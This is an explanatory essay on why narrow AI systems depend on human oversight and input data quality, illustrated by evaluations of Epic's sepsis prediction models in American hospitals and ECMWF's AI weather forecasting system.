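# Why narrow AI systems still depend on human oversight and the quality of input data

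## The argument and the terms it uses

Narrow artificial intelligence, or narrow AI, is software built and tested for one task or a few related tasks, such as reading breast X-rays or forecasting the weather. Hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use such systems, and governments have to decide how far these bodies may rely on them. A common argument in that debate is that today's AI systems are narrow, so people must supervise them, and the systems are only as reliable as their data and the ethical rules people apply to them.

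Step by step, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Today's AI systems are narrow.
2. Developers test a narrow system only on data that resemble the data it learned from.
3. The system often cannot tell when a new case falls outside those data.
4. People, and not the system, decide which errors matter most.
5. So people must supervise the system.
6. And its data limit its reliability, as do the ethical rules that people apply to it.

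The premise that today's AI systems are narrow now holds for only some of them, including the single-purpose tools that hospitals, police forces and weather services use. The strongest models of 2026 are general-purpose, meaning that people can use them for many tasks they weren't separately built for. A single large language model (a system that learned from enormous amounts of text) can write software, translate a contract and answer a medical question.

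Older evidence for the premise about testing comes from Granger's *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD that predates ChatGPT. It collects errors that nobody had thought to test for, because people rarely make them. A partly automated car drove at high speed into the side of a truck, which its software had mistaken for sky. Image classifiers labelled one patch of coloured pixels a cheetah and another an armadillo.

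The French computing institute Inria (2021) gives a simpler example of a system that cannot detect when a case is unlike its training data. A program trained to distinguish cats from dogs will still answer "cat" or "dog" when shown a human face. Such a program typically computes a score for each available answer and returns the one with the higher score, so a program with only two answers must assign one of them to the face. Developers can add a third answer for unfamiliar pictures, which is why the premise includes the word "often". But they then have to test that answer too, using only the unfamiliar pictures they thought to include.

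Granger argues that a person must decide what counts as an error. Any departure from a photocopier's specification is a fault, but a voice assistant such as Siri has no specification, so its errors are whatever a listener notices makes no sense. This argument is persuasive for conversation but much less so for many narrow systems, whose outputs can eventually be checked against what happened, such as whether it rained. Even then, somebody has to decide whether a missed storm is worse than a false warning, because no quantity of rainfall records can settle that.

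These premises do not establish that people must supervise. A person may also miss the errors that a system cannot detect, because they are tired, lack the relevant information, or show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence. The argument therefore also needs the premise that supervisors catch enough errors to justify their presence. This is an empirical claim that could be true of one system and false of another. A system that fails while a person checks every output would count against it. The conclusion itself would be weakened by a system that runs safely without such checks, at least if "supervise" strictly means checking every output.

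### Where the word "narrow" came from

The older word for "narrow" was "weak". In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) separated two claims about computers and minds. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Neither term referred to how many tasks a system could perform.

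Searle attacked the strong claim with the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with rules, written in English, for matching one set of Chinese symbols to another. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. His conclusion would be the same even if the man could answer questions on every subject.

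The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil used "narrow" differently, to describe the scope of a system's abilities. In a *Forbes* essay that Treder (2005) quoted at length in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, Kurzweil defined narrow AI as "machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks", and strong AI as machine intelligence with the full human range. His use of "narrow" was hardly dismissive, since his examples included programs that land aeroplanes and diagnose heart disease. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books, and gave the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. He thought it needlessly insulting to call such systems "weak", because Deep Blue was a strong chess player.

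Goertzel preferred to call the opposite of narrow AI "artificial general intelligence." Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested the phrase as a book title in about 2002, though Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 article. Wang and Goertzel later used it for research into machines that can apply their intelligence to many kinds of problems and to areas entirely new to them.

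By the time governments were writing AI strategies, the philosophical terms "strong" and "weak" AI had merged with the practical terms "general" and "narrow" AI. The Norwegian Government's *What is AI?* treats them as synonyms, while noting that narrow systems can still be powerful. *A definition of AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, defines narrow systems as those that perform "one or few specific tasks" and states, "Currently deployed AI systems are examples of narrow AI." That was a fair description in December 2018, and it has persisted. TechTarget's *What is narrow AI (weak AI)?*, an undated trade-site explainer, classes every modern AI system as narrow, including chatbots.

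In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) used the description to warn governments. He argued that AI systems had shown only that they could imitate "narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks", and that a program's success at chess or protein design was no evidence that it would work in the physical world or anywhere that safety was at stake. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He counted driverless cars among the disappointments and credited language models with a passable school essay. His account of what goes wrong with data and testing has held up better because it depends more on how systems learn than on how capable they were in 2023.

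### How a system learns, and how its data go wrong

Many narrow systems learn from labelled examples, a method called supervised learning. The High-Level Expert Group on AI explained it with the example of a cleaning machine that has to decide whether a floor is dirty. Developers gather pictures of floors, and a person labels each one "clean" or "dirty". The system computes an answer for each picture, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to bring the answers closer to the labels. The developers then test the system on pictures they held back from training.

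Suppose the system measures only the share of dark pixels in a picture, and its training pictures come from an office with a pale floor. Three clean floors show 1%, 2% and 3% dark pixels, and three dirty ones show 8%, 10% and 15%. Training finds a cut-off that separates the two groups, such as 5%. The system makes no mistakes on new pictures from the same office. But in a house with walnut floorboards, a spotless floor is 60% dark pixels, so the system classifies it as dirty and the machine keeps cleaning it.

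This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. The office test did not reveal it because every test picture came from the office. Holland Michel's own example is a medical triage or diagnostic system, which developers must train on data from patients statistically similar to those it will serve. Even records from a hospital elsewhere in the same country might make it perform worse. Data that were representative when collected will also not stay so forever, since the office, for example, may lay a darker carpet. Holland Michel adds that engineers often struggle to anticipate such changes before performance drops.

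A system's performance can drop sharply when its inputs differ from the data used to develop it. Granger recounts that in the 1990s, researchers on handwriting recognition were reporting success rates such as 91.4% and thought the problem was nearly solved. In the early 2000s, websites began to show visitors distorted letters, known as CAPTCHAs, to tell people from programs. People read them easily, but the recognition systems did very badly. By Granger's count, 14 years passed before anyone published a method that could reliably read many of the popular versions. The test was harsh because CAPTCHAs were designed to defeat software. Still, the earlier success rates were accurate only for the handwriting in the researchers' collections and didn't show how the same systems would do on anything else.

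Data can also be faulty when nothing has moved or changed. The training data may leave something out, such as pictures taken at night. The High-Level Expert Group on AI warned that when the examples are pictures or records of people, an unbalanced set can lead to unfair decisions that favour some groups over others. The labels can be wrong, or can record something slightly different from what people care about. If the person labelling the floors wrote "clean" wherever no crumbs were visible, the system will learn to ignore spilled juice. Holland Michel gives the example of a standardised test score, which is an incomplete indicator of what a student could achieve. A well-trained system may still receive bad data in use, for example from a camera with a smeared lens. The term "input data" covers both the training data, with their labels, and whatever the system receives in use.

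Faulty labels are especially hard to find because developers usually test a system against labels from the same source as those used to train it. If the labellers ignored juice, a system that also ignores it can still get a perfect score. Holland Michel makes the general point that test data can have the same defects as training data, so a high test score may only mean that the two sets share a fault.

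Programmers describe the dependence on data as "garbage in, garbage out". Holland Michel dislikes the saying because it suggests that good data guarantee a good system, when systems built on good data also fail. For example, a chatbot trained on a faithful sample of unmoderated internet forums would talk the way people do on those forums. He also claims that for a sufficiently complex task all data are "garbage", poorer and more biased than the reality they represent. The argument doesn't need this claim. In the pale-floored office, dark pixels were a very crude stand-in for dirt, but they were good enough.

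### Counting right and wrong flags

Many of the systems in this debate do one simple thing: they flag some cases and leave the rest alone. A flag can be right (a true positive) or wrong (a false positive). A case without a flag can likewise be a correct pass (a true negative) or a miss (a false negative). Four measures describe how these outcomes fall:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the system flags.
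- **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged.
- **Base rate** is the share of the population that has the condition in the first place.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

Suppose 1% of 1,000 people have a disease, and a system detects it with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system flags nine of the ten people who are ill. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 990 healthy people, which is 99.

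| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

So 108 people receive a flag and nine of them are ill, a positive predictive value of about 8%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083.

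Most people who hear "90% sensitivity and 90% specificity" expect something much better than one correct flag in twelve. But at a base rate of 1%, healthy people outnumber ill ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false flags than true ones. If 10% of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same system would produce 90 true flags and 90 false ones, and half its flags would be right. A developer who measures a system in a specialist clinic, where illness is common, and then sells it for screening the general public can therefore truthfully report a share of correct flags that will not hold for the buyer.

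The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. Perfect sensitivity would catch the tenth patient but raise the positive predictive value only to about 9%. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would cut the false flags from 99 to about ten, and nearly half of all flags would be correct.

Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure of a system when the condition is rare. The system in the table gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, or 90%. A system that never flagged anybody would score 99%, but it would be useless because it would miss everyone who has the condition.

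These numbers don't determine how many false flags are acceptable. Most flagging systems compute a score and flag everything above a cut-off, so whoever sets the cut-off chooses how many missed cases to accept in return for fewer false flags. If a flag leads to a cheap second test for a deadly disease, 99 false flags may be acceptable for the sake of nine early diagnoses. If it leads to a fraud investigation, 99 innocent people fall under suspicion. Holland Michel argues in the Chatham House paper that the efficiency gained from a fraud detection system is "in no way comparable" to the harm of a wrongful accusation, and that it is misleading to treat risk as something to weigh against benefit. This is a serious reason not to build certain systems at all. But an agency that already uses one still has to weigh risk against benefit, because its choice of cut-off determines how many false accusations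 it accepts to catch more fraud.

### Two kinds of oversight, and ethical frameworks

Supervising an AI system can mean two different jobs. In case-by-case review, a person checks all outputs, or all outputs of a certain kind, before they take effect. Policy writers often call this a "human in the loop". In system-level monitoring, people track the system's overall performance and can restrict it or switch it off.

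The table shows how much these differ. A doctor who reviews every flag sees 108 patients and, with perfect judgement, sends 99 of them home. The doctor never sees the one ill person among the 892 without a flag. Somebody would have to examine everyone to find that person, and the system would then save no work.

A monitoring team looks for changes across many cases. If the system usually flags about 108 people in every 1,000 and one month flags 200, the team knows without reading individual records that something has changed, perhaps the patients or a piece of equipment. By then some patients may already have been harmed. The team also needs to learn the true answer for a sample of cases, including unflagged ones, because the number of flags doesn't show how many cases the system missed. Evidence that case-by-case review works is therefore not evidence that monitoring works, or the reverse,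 and a person could reject case-by-case review for a given system while insisting on monitoring.

An ethical framework is a set of principles and procedures, such as fairness tests and consultation with the people affected, that guides how an organisation builds and uses a system. The organisation uses it to make decisions that cannot be derived from the data, including how many false flags to accept and who will bear the consequences. Holland Michel doubts that engineers can write such principles into software, because a concept like fairness cannot be reduced to a numerical target. He expects more from changes in the organisations that build and run the systems, and he wants the rules fitted to each use, because a measure that works for a warehouse packing robot will not be adequate for a system that looks for welfare fraud.

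## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals: labels, local data and false alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, and patients do better when antibiotics and fluids start early. But the early signs are vague, and doctors miss cases. Many hospitals therefore use software that checks patient records for signs of sepsis.

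The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the most widely used of these programs. Epic Systems supplies it with the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. The model uses information already in a patient's record, such as age, pulse, laboratory results and medicines, to compute a score from 0 to 100, usually every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen cut-off, the software alerts staff. At the two Houston emergency departments studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), the alert interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the patient's chart.

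After an alert, staff decide whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. The program does none of this itself, so staff review cases one by one, at least for patients with an alert. Doctors and nurses may well notice sepsis without an alert, so an alert is useful mainly when it comes before they have noticed it.

### Version 1 and the dispute over its accuracy

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

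The main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an area of 1, and a coin toss has an area of 0.5. Epic reported areas between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but the model reached only 0.63 at Michigan.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis at the hospital's cut-off score of 6, a sensitivity of 33%. At that cut-off, it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and about one in eight of those patients had sepsis (a positive predictive value of 12%).

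Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms, but the model would miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The choice of cut-off also cannot explain the area under the curve of 0.63, because this measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible cut-offs.

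Epic also argued, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had found much the same number but saw it as a weakness, since 183 is only 7% of the patients with sepsis. An early warning could have mattered a great deal to those 183 people, but the model flagged roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients for each of the 183.

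### Labels and clues that came from doctors

The labels were one suspected cause of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments, so the codes are an unreliable record of who had sepsis. Epic had also timed the start of sepsis by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory work. In effect, the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and its labels were late or wrong whenever doctors recognised it late or not at all.

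Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The two sides had defined sepsis and its starting time differently, and the model did better under Epic's definition. A later study fits this explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another team tested version 1 against diagnosis codes and obtained an area under the curve of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The test was at a different hospital, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. But one would expect a high score if the model and its test shared the same faulty labels, as with the cleaning machine whose trainers ignored spilled juice.

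The other suspected cause was the model's input data. Version 1's inputs included antibiotic orders, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A high score could therefore simply reflect the doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered by evaluating the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The first evaluation used every score up to discharge. The second used only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third also excluded every score that came after a sign that staff were already responding: an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria)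 or a lactate measurement (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

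An area of 0.47 is slightly worse than a coin toss. The last positive predictive value is about what choosing patients at random would have produced, because 4.9% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis.

The decline may be partly because the record contains fewer test results early in a stay, which would give any model less to work with. Still, in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the criteria, so scores that depended on such orders would usually have come too late to help much. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, said she suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

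The timing was no better in Houston, where Ostermayer and colleagues calculated a median warning time of 0 minutes among patients who had both sepsis and an alert. Half of these patients' alerts came after sepsis had begun. The alert came in the six hours before sepsis in only 14.7% of cases.

### Shortcut learning

Relying on antibiotic orders is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system learns a clue that accompanies the right answer in its data but is not what people wanted it to detect. Ordinary training does not prevent this when the clue predicts the labels well, as a doctor's antibiotic order predicts a later sepsis diagnosis.

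In a well-known earlier example, from the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups trained programs to detect the disease in chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. But the X-rays of infected patients often came from different collections than those of uninfected patients. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained programs of this kind and found that the programs performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. They also found that the edges of the image, and the letters marking the left and right sides of the body, had influenced the programs' answers. These details differ between hospitals, so the programs had partly learned to recognise where a picture came from.

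Testing at a new hospital revealed the X-ray programs' flaw because the clue they relied on no longer worked there. A sepsis model's reliance on antibiotic orders is harder to detect, because doctors everywhere prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. Such a model can perform well at many hospitals without giving doctors any new information. Evaluators have to check what staff already knew when the model produced each score, as Kamran and colleagues did.

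### One model for many hospitals

Epic built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations and then offered the same model to everyone. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, its performance varied widely and was worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

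*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine results separately. The area under the curve ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The average across these and two evaluations from Michigan was 0.65. None of the eleven reached the bottom of Epic's published range. A buyer who relied on that range would have been badly misled about most of these hospitals, even if the figures were accurate for the ones where Epic had tested the model.

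### Version 2 and local retraining

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, a large collection of decision trees, and its developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients. Four health systems did so before *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters.

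The researchers set the cut-off at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases there. This let them compare the number of false alarms.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cut-off for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
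| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's area under the curve had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2's scores remained useful even when the researchers counted only those from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with an area of 0.80 to 0.90. A shortage of early data is therefore a less convincing explanation for version 1's sharp drop in performance, since version 2 also worked with incomplete records.

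Most alerts at Michigan were false. Out of 1,000 encounters, 41 involved sepsis. The model detected 60% of these, or about 25, and missed 16. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the 959 encounters without sepsis, or about 163. Staff therefore received alerts for about 188 patients, of whom about 25 had sepsis.

These figures leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because early scores are too erratic. Patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, without a blood count, had no usable score, so the researchers excluded them. Counting them as misses would have lowered Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. That may be too harsh, since staff had evidently begun to treat many of these patients and hardly needed an alert. But the model can't produce a useful alert for a patient who has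 no reliable score, and how often this happens depends partly on how quickly the hospital's laboratory works.

A hospital can't rely on another hospital's cut-off for sepsis alerts. Emory and Michigan had both retrained the model on their own data, but a cut-off of 37 caught 60% of the cases at Emory, while Michigan needed a cut-off as low as 14 to catch the same share. Emory's setting would therefore have missed more patients at Michigan.

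It is unclear how much the retraining itself helped, because all four sites in the study had done it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 without local retraining at three Boston-area hospitals. The model scored 0.86 on a similar patient-level measure, well within the range of the retrained models. This suggests that much of the improvement came from Epic's new model and labels, though it doesn't prove that retraining is useless, because the hospitals were different.

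Testing a model that staff already use presents another difficulty. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the clinical definition of sepsis, so the alert could help create the label used to judge it correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledged this risk, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals switched models. The evaluations by Tuttle and Dutta are also reassuring, because the model produced good results by the same measure while running silently, with its scores hidden from staff.

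### When experts disagree about the right label

Epic's switch from billing codes to a clinical definition was an improvement, but there is more than one clinical definition. Dutta and colleagues tested one locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 encounters in the nine-hospital Mass General Brigham system. They graded its scores against three definitions that American medicine uses for different purposes.

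| Definition | Main purpose | Encounters with sepsis | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality to the government | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Tracking sepsis in the population | 3,881 | 0.85 |

All three rows use the same patients and scores but different rules for deciding who had sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. SEP-1 requires organ trouble and signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse or an abnormal temperature. The Adult Sepsis Event definition has stricter criteria for infection and requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

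The model scored highest on SEP-1, although its developers had trained it on Sepsis-3. But SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, and with a lower base rate, a larger share of the alerts will be false.

When Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the area for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, and they concluded that the model had not lost significant accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. That conclusion seems a little generous given the lactate result. But a second measure, which tends to rise when sepsis is more common among the patients counted, went up as the area fell, so the lactate restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as the timing. At the four health systems in the Wong and Currey study, removing scores after the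 lactate order made little difference.

Correcting a mistyped temperature or repairing a faulty monitor improves a hospital's data, but it doesn't settle which patients count as having sepsis. Even perfectly accurate records would produce 5,832 cases under one definition and 2,366 under another. The choice between them depends on what the hospital wants the alerts for. A hospital that wants a better score on the government's quality measure has reason to use SEP-1, while a doctor who wants to treat patients earlier may prefer a definition that includes more doubtful cases. Judging a system's reliability therefore requires someone to decide which label counts as correct, as well as accurate data.

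The labels also miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognised. Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it from hospital records, counts only patients who eventually received a culture and antibiotics. If the model alerts for a patient whose sepsis was never recognised, the alert counts as a false alarm. A warning would be most valuable for these patients, but this kind of evaluation cannot show how many of them the model finds.

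### The work that falls to hospital staff

A hospital has to test the model on its own patients before relying on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues strongly recommend this, and they note that many hospitals install such tools without doing so. The advice still applies to version 1. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. An editorial accompanying the 2021 Michigan study urged hospitals to employ data scientists for this work, as they employ clinicians to adapt national treatment guidelines. Hiring data scientists is harder for a small rural hospital than for a university hospital.

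Staff must then choose a cut-off, and the right one depends on how much time they have. At Mass General Brigham, a cut-off of 9 would catch 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would also flag 21% of all encounters, and staff would have to evaluate almost nine patients to find one with sepsis. A dedicated team might accept that workload, but a doctor with a full emergency department might start to dismiss the alerts unread, and detecting 82% of cases would then be of little use.

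Repeat alerts add to the burden. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted individual scores instead of patients, they found that staff would have to manage 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. They advise hospitals to silence repeats for a period after each alert, such as eight hours. In their simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts but couldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

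Silencing alerts can also hide a needed warning, because a patient who later develops sepsis often sets off a false alarm early in the stay, and the silence that follows can last into the hours before onset. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual patient-by-patient grading overstates a model's performance. For a patient with sepsis, their version of this grading used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alarms. When they graded each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated silencing alerts for eight hours.

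This result comes from one health system and a model that was not retrained locally. Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon with a retrained model, although their counting method differed. Silencing alerts in effect changes the warning system, so a hospital that does this should test the system again with silencing switched on.

Who receives the alert matters too. One hospital system sent alerts from COMPOSER, a different sepsis model, to nurses, who decided whether to call a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* reports that nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, and that the patients in those cases were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. The nurses reviewed each alert, which also spared doctors many interruptions.

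### Whether alerts help patients

Better predictions are useful only if they change what happens to patients, and even a weak model can sometimes do this. Before version 2 existed, researchers at MetroHealth ran a randomised study of Epic's alerts among 598 emergency patients with sepsis. Staff saw the alerts for one group, while the software silenced them for the other, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, they spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

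This is the best evidence in favour of Epic's model, and it contrasts with the poor results from Michigan. But it comes from a single emergency department, where version 1 seems to have predicted sepsis better than it did at Michigan. The alert also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the quicker treatment may be due as much to the pharmacist as to the prediction.

Trials of other alerts have had mixed results. In a randomised study by Scott and colleagues, summarised in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions*, doctors who could see warnings of septic shock gave early treatment to 39.0% of patients, compared with 38.9% without the warnings. A much larger trial of 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals found that electronic screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening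 Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. But *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that those alerts used a short clinical checklist and no machine learning. Prompting staff to look at a patient may therefore help even when the prediction behind the prompt is very simple.

Evidence that version 2 saves lives is much weaker. Neither of the large 2026 evaluations of the retrained model measured its effect on deaths. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared outcomes at one health system before and after staff could see Epic's scores, though the study's summary doesn't specify the version. After the change, 1.21% of inpatients died, while a statistical model based on earlier patients predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted, which counts against the worry that alerts lead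 to needless treatment. But the fall in deaths is suspiciously large. It amounts to a third of expected deaths, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths. Unless the alerts prevented almost every sepsis-related death, something else must also have changed, such as the mix of patients or other parts of their care.

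## AI weather forecasting: strong results that rest on curated data

Weather services find out within days whether a forecast was right, while a hospital may never learn whether a sepsis alert was correct. Narrow AI has also overtaken older weather forecasting methods on many measures.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model, which solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, alongside its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which learned from records of past weather. A version of AIFS that makes a single forecast entered service in February 2025. An ensemble version, which makes many forecasts to show the range of possible weather, followed in July.

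AIFS has been more accurate than the physical model in most respects. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller. Its rain forecasts are about 10% better, so they stay useful for half a day to a day longer. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) much more accurately, but it makes the storms too weak, so its errors in strength are generally larger. Version 2, which went live in May 2026, added ocean waves. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in wave height were about 10% smaller than the physical model's.

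### How an AI weather model learns

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Observations leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, so scientists run a physical model through past decades and keep correcting it to fit the available measurements. This produces a complete grid of temperatures, winds and pressures for each moment. The usual choice is ECMWF's ERA5, whose grid points are about 30 km apart. ECMWF trained the second ensemble version of AIFS on ERA5 data for 1979–2022, then adjusted it using the centre's more recent daily estimates of the weather.

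Nobody has to label these examples by hand, because the right answer for noon is simply the reanalysis for 6 p.m. The system learns a rule of this form:

weather in six hours = M(weather now, θ)

Here M is the neural network and θ is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts. To forecast further ahead, the software feeds each answer back in as the new current weather, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Such models are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physical models, according to *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025).

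The error measure used in training affects what the system predicts. Suppose a town has an even chance of reaching 30°C or 38°C next week, depending on whether a cold front arrives. Many AI models are trained to minimise the average squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is 34°C, which will not occur. If the local record is 36°C, such a model forecasts no new record despite a 50% chance of one. An ensemble avoids this problem because about half of its forecasts can show 38°C and half 30°C.

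ECMWF faced a related choice with version 2 of the single-forecast AIFS. Its forecasts are less smooth than version 1's and therefore have a slightly higher average error. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still considered version 2 more useful.

### The starting state

A forecast also needs a description of the current weather at every point on the grid. ECMWF produces this description, called an analysis, by adjusting a short forecast from its physical model to fit the latest observations from satellites, aircraft, weather stations and other sources. AIFS therefore depends on a physical model for most of its training data and for the starting state of each forecast.

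The second dependence caused trouble when ECMWF prepared its 2026 upgrade of the physical model. The upgrade improved the treatment of sea ice and of the exchange between ocean and atmosphere, which changed the analysis. When ECMWF's staff started the old version of AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%, according to Clare and colleagues. This is distribution shift, even though the change was meant to improve the data. AIFS had learned from the old analysis, including its quirks, and the more realistic starting state differed from that training data.

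The staff had five months of trial data from the upgraded physical model for retraining AIFS. When the last stage of training used only this data, the system either fitted those few months too closely or failed to learn how the new analysis behaved, depending on the settings. Mixing the new data with older analyses worked better, and version 2 went into service together with the upgrade.

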